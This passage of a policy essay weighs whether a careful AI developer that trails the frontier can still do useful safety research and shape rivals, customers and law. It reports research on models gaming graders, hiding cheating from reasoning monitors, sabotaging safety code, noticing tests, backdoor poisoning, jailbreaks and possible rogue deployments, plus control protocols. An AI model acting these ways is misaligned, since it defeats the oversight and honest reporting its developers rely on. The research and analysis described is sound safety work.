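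Competition could push this much further without anybody deciding to be reckless. Suppose a company commits to spending 10% more on safety than its rivals, who begin at 100 units and cut their spending by a fifth each year, to 80, 64 and then 51. The careful company's spending falls from 110 to 88, 70 and 56. It has kept its commitment and can honestly call itself the most careful developer in the industry, although it spends about half as much as it did at the start. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. If the industry's standards fell, Anthropic could meet that expectation with weaker protections than it has now.

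Resignations can reveal this kind of change. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic. One resignation is weak evidence, since the people who leave are usually the most dissatisfied and don't see what happens afterwards. Silence from former staff is also weak evidence if their contracts forbid criticism. Anthropic promises that its contracts will not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, so silence there would be somewhat more reassuring than at a company that makes no such promise.

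Anthropic answers that it has repeatedly given up revenue and part of its lead. Besides the strict limits on biology questions and the Mythos hold, Amodei's list for Calvin included support for California's SB 53 and for chip export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, a clash with the US defence department, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public-benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The clash with the Pentagon did carry a business risk, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus lists the Pentagon among the dangers to the company.

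Some of Anthropic's protections have also improved since the pledge ended. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of its public goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways to trick the filters that block help with biological weapons, and does so at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic made that comparison itself. Mathur reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though Amodei said that other companies were finding flaws on a similar scale.

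These sacrifices count in favour of calling Anthropic careful, but Calvin lists evidence against it, including the dropped pledge and a separate legal compliance framework that, in his view, contains no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. He also cites a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, in which Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a configuration error and not to the models' goals.

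A sacrifice that a company chooses at the time also differs from one it promised in advance. A company makes the first kind when it judges it can afford to, whereas a promise matters most when keeping it has become expensive. When Anthropic announced the November delay, it had plenty of cash, its revenue was growing and its shares had just begun trading. A delay would be better evidence if Anthropic chose it while losing customers and trailing a rival.

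## Whether useful safety research needs the most capable models

In arguing against a unilateral pause, Anthropic assumes that a developer that stops loses its ability to do safety research. It has held a version of this view since 2023, when it wrote that the need to study frontier systems was a major reason for its existence. Whether this is true for Marram depends on the research. A small laboratory can answer some safety questions with a model it trains itself, but others concern behaviour that nobody has seen outside a leading company's latest training run.

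### Small models and old ones

In October 2025, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents online in the hope that a developer will train on them. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, tiny by frontier standards. About 250 planted documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. The researchers left open whether the result extends to much larger models or to more harmful behaviour.

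O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models had little knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found it hard to teach them with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text. The models could still use dangerous information that a user included in a question.

Marram could have run both experiments on a small fraction of its chips, and being two years behind would not have made the experiments worse. Their results are about how training works in general, so they stay useful until developers build models in a very different way.

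### Models already on sale

Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 samples of computer code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The model then gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave people, in about 20% of its replies to a chosen set of unrelated questions. GPT-4o was nine months old, and OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, so the researchers needed no special permission. They also found a weaker effect in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

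The finding held up on stronger systems. OpenAI reproduced it that June in o3-mini, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering. In November, Anthropic found something similar in a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. That model also tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

Another example comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are secretly hostile. In April 2025 it used Claude models that were already on sale to test ways to stop a model from slipping harmful commands into its work on a computer. When a command looked suspicious, the program had the model try again and compared the attempts. This cut the success rate of attacks from 58% to 7%, while honest performance fell by about 5%.

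Much safety research uses weaker models even when researchers could use the best ones, because weaker models are cheaper and more convenient. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* predicts that this will become more common once AI does most of the research. Computing power would then be scarcer than researchers' time, and small models need less computing power.

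### Problems that appear only in the newest models

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The model wrote so often about suspecting a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much from the results about how the model would behave elsewhere. Older models rarely did this, so a researcher who had only those models would not have encountered the problem.

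METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, sometimes by altering the program that measured its score. A weaker model might have had the same tendency to cheat but lacked the skill to do it.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their best internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could set up a rogue deployment, in which copies run without any human knowing. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it withstand serious attempts to shut it down. Nobody could have learned this from a year-old model, because the answer depended partly on what the current agents could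 do.

Marram could buy access to a leader's newest released model, as any other customer can, and test it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did.

Such access is unreliable, though. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing. Outsiders also have to wait for any model that a leading developer holds back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

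### Watching a model being trained

In March 2025, OpenAI described an experiment on a reasoning model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. OpenAI then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI could discover this only because it could change the model's training, and the result gives developers who want to catch bad behaviour a reason not to penalise it in the reasoning.

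Apollo needed OpenAI's help in the same way for a study published that September. OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception. o3's rate of covert misbehaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the fall may have come from the model recognising more often that it was being tested.

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest recent case for studying training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the failures behind the attack, because they arose much earlier in development. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release, when the developer's own staff may have been using it for months.

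Unlike Apollo, Marram has a complete training process of its own, so it can run OpenAI's penalty experiment on its own models without asking anyone and publish the full result. Anthropic's study of cheating used training tasks of an earlier generation, which suggests that a model doesn't have to be new for its training to be informative. But if the leaders adopted a new training method, Marram would learn of its side effects only when the leaders published them or when Marram adopted the method itself.

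### What open weights allow

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The best of these models are mostly Chinese and trail the most capable models by roughly six or seven months. A researcher with a copy can examine the calculations inside the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and run the same version years later to check an old result. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper said it was hard to overstate how beneficial the resulting safety research is.

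METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. METR did the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement, which was possible because the weights were public. The June 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's 2025 models had about the same autonomous abilities as frontier models from late 2024.

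Downloadable models usually come without their training data, the tasks used in reinforcement learning and the intermediate versions. Outsiders also can't learn from the download how the developer uses the model internally, or whether its staff read the warnings from their monitoring software. The largest models need more chips than most universities have. Criminals can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager looked for a compromise in which a developer keeps its weights and gives researchers online access limited to what their work requires.

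Open weights limit the damage to Marram from falling behind. The best open model might be several months ahead of Marram's own. For most experiments, Marram's researchers would do better to download a competitor's model than to use their own, and they would be no worse off if Marram fell two years behind. This protection depends on companies continuing to release open models.

### Bodies that build no frontier models

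METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, has produced some of the best evidence on what leading models can do, including the estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. It has also changed what a developer wrote. METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review and expected the public report to change accordingly. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

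AISI has the advantage of being part of a government. In September 2025, OpenAI said that AISI's testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. OpenAI had shown the testers parts of its safeguards that ordinary users never see.

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million, is working on "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could guard an ordinary agent by blocking any action that seemed too likely to cause harm. Bengio said such a guard must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. If so, the method would eventually need frontier models, though OpenAI's experiment gives some hope that a weaker model can do the job if it can read the stronger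 one's reasoning.

None of these organisations sells a model to hospitals or has to recover the cost of training one. If Marram existed only to do safety research, its owners would have to explain why they weren't funding METR instead. They could reasonably answer that Marram can experiment on training and fund the work from its revenue.

### What embedded evaluators received in 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with some of the access that employees have. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, though the arrangements differ considerably.

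| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, some unreleased, with versions from during training, training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | The staff messaging system, and substantive talks with unapproved employees unless OpenAI is told |
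| Publication | No veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the Anthropic terms, which are the most generous of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

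At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including versions of the model saved during training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

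Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

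Developers can still withdraw this access or make it less useful. In the pilot for its Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company leave silently at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

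Marram would struggle to get any of these terms, because a leader that hides its model architecture from METR is unlikely to let a competitor's staff work in its offices. In this respect, a careful company that keeps selling models may be worse placed than a nonprofit. Marram could perhaps do more good by lending researchers to METR on condition that they shared nothing they learned there with Marram.

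### Whether the leaders use what others find

Betley and colleagues' work led to a safety method that a leading developer now uses. They noticed that the harmful side effects mostly disappeared if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. In October 2025, two groups developed this into a method called inoculation prompting. A month later, Anthropic reported that telling a model during training that cheating on its tasks was acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by at least 75%, though the model still cheated. The company said it had started using the method to train Claude.

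Redwood's work on hostile models has also spread to Google DeepMind, which drew on it in a safety plan published in April 2025. The plan treats monitoring as a second line of defence in case alignment fails. A published plan is weaker evidence of adoption than a change in how the company trains its models would be.

Other developers have neglected well-known methods. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Techniques for resisting such jailbreaks had been public for years.

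A company can also fail to follow advice that it accepts. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed Mythos's written reasoning to the code that graded the model in about 8% of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI had warned about this kind of pressure a year earlier.

Some critics argue that safety research can make things worse. If researchers invent a safeguard that takes time to apply, careful developers adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. The lead then passes to a more reckless company than would have held it without the safeguard. On this view, safety research favors careless developers unless laws require safeguards, and the money would do more good if it went to lobbying.

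The argument works for safeguards that take a lot of resources, but research can also reduce what they require. In early 2025, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests added about 24% to the computing power needed to answer users. A year later, the company reported a version that added about 1%. A reckless developer that rejected the first version might accept the second, especially if it wanted to avoid a scandal. Inoculation prompting requires only a few added words. Making safeguards less demanding narrows the speed gap between careful and reckless developers, whereas inventing another demanding test widens it.

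Marram is well placed to make safeguards cheaper. Its hospital customers want low prices and reliable filters, so it gains commercially from this research, and it can measure the cost of safeguards in real use. If Marram published the method, a leading developer could adopt it even if it had little regard for Marram or little concern about catastrophe.

### How fast the value falls

Suppose a safety method has a 75% chance of carrying over from one generation of models to the next, and the leaders release a new generation every six months. If Marram develops the method on a model that is a year old, the chance that it still works on the leaders' newest model is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. If the model is two years old, the chance is about 32%. These chances matter most if nobody retests the method. A leader that tests it and finds that it fails loses a few days of work, so even a method with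 a one-in-three chance may be worth trying if it would take few resources to use.

Warnings about new behaviour lose value much faster. If Marram could study a dangerous tendency only after it appeared in its own models, it would publish its findings about a year after the leaders first had the problem. By then, they might already have released two more generations. Buying access to the leaders' models would remove most of that delay for released models but none of it for unreleased ones.

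Marram's weaker models slow its engineers and would also slow its safety researchers. This would matter less if chip supply came to limit automated research more than model quality did.

The loss therefore comes in steps. A developer loses its view of the newest training methods within weeks or months of losing the lead. It then loses little more until its models are about six or seven months behind, and after that open models keep most experiments from getting worse. As a rough guess, a year's lag would reduce the value of Marram's safety research by about a third, and a second year by perhaps another tenth, as long as new open models keep coming out and the leaders keep selling theirs. The lost third would include the work most likely to catch an incident like the attack on Hugging Face before it happened.

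## Influence through example, recruits, customers and law

Leading developers can adopt a safety method no matter who invented it, but a careful developer can also influence them in other ways. Rivals may copy its policies, or change their own for fear of losing staff and customers to it, and lawmakers may base rules for all developers on its practices.

Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" covers most of these kinds of influence. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition then gives its rivals a reason to adopt it. Amodei stresses that the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is mostly implicit. Its implicitness also makes it hard for outsiders to check.

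### Does the example have to come from the leader?

Amodei thinks the race to the top works less powerfully from behind because a leader can pull others upward "with more force", but he doesn't estimate how much more. Mowshowitz thinks this admission weakens the case for racing, because a leader also provokes its rivals into racing towards superintelligence. If a company can set nearly the same example from second or joint first place, it gains little by leading and does more harm.

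The disagreement is about two quantities, and both could be small. The figures below are invented, in percentage points of catastrophic risk.

| Position | Risk removed by example | Risk added by speeding up the field | Net reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A few months behind | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A year behind | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

On these figures, the best position is close behind the leader. If the example set by a company a few months behind removed only 0.5 points, leading would be better. Mowshowitz's argument applies to a company in second place, not to one like Marram, whose example might be too easy to ignore.

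### What rivals copied

The best-known case of copying involves Anthropic's 2023 policy on catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its version that December, but Google DeepMind took longer than "a few months" and published its version the following May.

Governments were pressing for the same thing. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including these three. The British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before 16 companies promised at a second summit, in Seoul, to publish such documents. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also promoted the idea of a responsible scaling policy and advised Anthropic on it.

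The timing therefore fits government pressure at least as well as it fits copying. The design of the frameworks is better evidence for copying. All three companies tied stronger protections to specific dangerous abilities, and a government request for "a safety policy" would not by itself have produced that structure. But METR could have spread the design without Anthropic. Anthropic's example probably shaped what its rivals wrote and may have made them write it sooner. If they would have published something similar six months later anyway, Anthropic's example brought the protections forward by six months.

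In September 2023, Anthropic's best model, Claude 2, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic's case is the strongest evidence that a company can set an example without leading, though it was a close competitor and its rivals were already watching it.

Anthropic also says that some companies have added filters against biological weapons similar to those it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI used comparable filters two months later for ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as highly capable in biology. OpenAI may have done so independently of Anthropic's example, because the companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time and OpenAI's own framework already called for stronger protections at that level of ability.

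The practice of embedding evaluators spread much faster. Altman matched Amodei's commitment within days, and by the end of September 2026 a voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic was at or near the frontier by then, which fits the claim that leading developers have more influence. But the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier may also have sped things up, because every developer needed something to offer a worried public.

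Companies can copy each other's exceptions to safety rules as well as the rules themselves. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it gave itself the option to lower its requirements if a careless rival reached a dangerous level of capability first, much like a footnote in an earlier Anthropic policy. A careful developer that relaxes a rule may therefore lead other companies to do the same.

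Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this part of its plan mostly failed. In biology, its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for others to act. Marram would be in a worse position to raise this alarm, because its models would reach each threshold about a year after the leaders' models.

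### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei's most specific evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice X. When these candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail".

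Losing staff over a safety policy might lead a rival to change it. Suppose a rival loses ten researchers in a year, each worth $5 million to it, and four say they left because it forbids staff to publish safety warnings. If the rival believes them, it will estimate that the rule costs it $20 million a year, and it may decide that dropping the rule is cheaper.

But the rival may be wrong to believe them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and may cite X for that reason. If only one of the four was sincere, the rule really cost $5 million. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good, because the exaggeration would push rivals towards more care, at least until their recruiters learned that Amodei asks new staff to say this, which he has now made public.

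Amodei's account is weak evidence. He doesn't name a practice, a company or a date, and he can't see why a rival made a decision. A rival can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. Rivals' recruiting records would be better evidence if they showed that candidates mentioned a practice and that managers changed it soon afterwards for that reason.

Marram could have this effect without being large, since by Amodei's account a few candidates are enough, but it would have to win people the leaders badly want. Many of the best engineers prefer to work on the best models, and leaders can usually pay more. Marram might still attract safety researchers, but a leader that cared little about safety might not mind losing them.

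### A customer that could switch

Amodei makes weaker claims about influence through customers than through recruits. In 2026, Anthropic had a public dispute with one of the world's most powerful customers.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also reached the military's classified networks through Palantir, a software company, and was the only AI model available there, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). That made Anthropic very hard to replace. OpenAI, Google and xAI had models on the unclassified networks and had lifted their ordinary safeguards for that work.

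In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using a company's products in Pentagon work. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Fortune (2026) reported that no American company had received the label before, and within hours of the declaration OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified networks.

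OpenAI claimed that its Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. It said the agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Tillipman (2026) finds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the main difference is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's contract defines its limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud on its own terms, with filters it can update, but outsiders don't know what would happen if a filter blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful.

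The terms changed again within days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. Altman, who admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", announced new wording by 2 March. It forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Tillipman questions the word "intentionally", because the ban may not cover information about Americans that the military gathers while looking for something else.

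This is better evidence for the race to the top than Amodei's account of hiring, because the pressure and the change are both on record. It also suggests a danger in recruiting. The protesters could press OpenAI because they still worked there. If Marram had hired them all, its staff would have been more principled, but OpenAI would have faced less opposition.

By 1 May the Pentagon had classified agreements with seven companies. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) names them as SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. All seven accepted "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Anthropic, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters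 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake because the lead might change every month or even every week.

#### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, finding that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

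Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the rulings differ. The statute in the California case requires a bad motive, and the judge found none. The appeals court held that the other statute, a 2018 law on government purchasing, does not require one. The majority considered it enough that Claude had refused some requests and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, since a model that refused orders during fighting could cause deaths. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

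The government needed only one win, so contractors that use Claude in federal work still face legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

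#### How much a supplier can insist on

A buyer will accept a supplier's restrictions only while it would lose more by switching. Suppose a defence ministry values Anthropic's model at 100 and the best alternative at 90, and changing suppliers costs it 5. It will then accept restrictions that lower the value of Anthropic's model to it by up to 15. If Marram's model is worth only 75 to the same ministry and the leader's is worth 100, Marram can't impose any restrictions and would have to offer the ministry something extra to keep it as a customer.

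Altman publicly made a similar calculation, hoping that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to agree to anything. Anthropic's experience is evidence against relying on capability, because being the only supplier on the classified networks didn't protect it. The Pentagon had reasons beyond model quality, though, and it accepted temporary disruption to get its way.

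Hospitals often want limits that a defence ministry would consider a nuisance. A hospital that insists on strict handling of patient records and a model that doesn't change without notice will pay Marram to provide both. So Marram can keep customers who already want a careful developer, but it has little power to impose the same limits on those who don't. Hospitals' preferences affect the leading developers only if those developers want hospitals' business enough to change their main products.

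Anthropic lost its say over how the military uses AI in the dispute, but its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion by May, according to The Next Web. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could still lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, Nolan reports.

The fate of Anthropic's two limits is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published principles in July that rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. A form of both limits therefore survived Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says it already held these views, so Anthropic may deserve credit only for making them harder to abandon.

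The punishment may instead discourage other developers from setting safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials warn that companies won't set safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting. Marram's managers, who might also want government customers, could decide against safeguards after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

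### From voluntary policies to law

A law applies even to companies that ignore a good example or are reckless enough not to mind losing idealistic recruits. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Instrument | Taken from voluntary practice | What the authorities added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million per violation |
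| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 | A safety framework and a safety report for each model | Supervision by the EU's AI Office |

Signing the European code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act.

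Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform these rules. That is likely, since the policies were published first and the legal duties resemble them. It is much less clear that lawmakers listened because Anthropic was a leading AI developer.

The history of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, suggests otherwise. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report guided SB 53, which asks less of developers than SB 1047 did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it, when most of the drafting was over.

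By then, several rival companies had published frameworks, so Newsom could require something the industry already claimed to do. Wide adoption probably mattered more than which company led. Anthropic helped make the practice normal, starting while it was behind OpenAI. It had less success with Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that safety had not gained meaningful traction at the federal level, although its models had improved greatly since 2023.

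Marram could give lawmakers evidence of what outside testing costs. If a leading developer's lobbyists said that four weeks of it would ruin a company, Marram could open its accounts and show what it had spent. The lobbyists would reply that testing a year-old model is easier, and they might be right.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's supporters have often argued that leading in AI gives a company a say in policy in Washington. In October 2026, outsiders saw what Anthropic had asked for when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to a few congressional offices.

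Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and have independent evaluators assess them. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

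The critics included some of Anthropic's usual allies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the evaluators could certify themselves. The judge would have to consider how a halt might hurt the developer and its users, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model running. The draft would also override much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

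Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House had introduced in July. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock's best argument for the weak shutdown power, which is that somebody who took safety seriously might still limit that power if they didn't trust the president to use it fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after the Pentagon's designation and the June order that cut off foreigners from its newest models. Mowshowitz thought the company feared rules against itself more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

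Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a long statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company wanted states to keep an important role, and that the high thresholds for harm came from California law. He also noted that a court could halt a model that a company used only internally. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a big improvement, but pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face would not have reached the thresholds.

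Amodei's essay of 30 November was closer to what the critics wanted. He proposed that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Tech Trenches considers the private draft a better guide than the public essay to what Anthropic wants from Congress. But the essay came after the backlash, so the critics may have changed the company's mind.

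The episode weakens the argument that a careful company needs to lead in order to shape the law. Anthropic had access to lawmakers, and they wanted to see its draft, but the draft was weaker than an existing bill. A leader has more to lose from strict rules than a trailing company. If Congress had passed the draft in place of stronger state laws, Anthropic's influence might have raised the chance of a catastrophe.

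Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic consistently asks for rules that favour it over its competitors. Marram would invite the same suspicion. If a law required every developer to do four weeks of outside testing and two weeks of limited release, Marram's extra time per model would fall from 12 weeks to 6. Marram would gain commercially from a law that also made the world safer, and lawmakers would be right to ask for evidence other than its word.

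### Why a law need not depend on who leads

SB 53 applies to any company that passes its thresholds for computing power and revenue. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, or a new company overtakes both, the duties apply to the new leader without anyone having to persuade it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf expects voluntary monitors to become too close to the companies that host them.

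Laws are especially valuable when the least careful developer determines the total risk. In the four-developer example, the total stays at 10% if only two of Marram's three rivals halve their risk, but a law that made all three do so would cut it to 5%.

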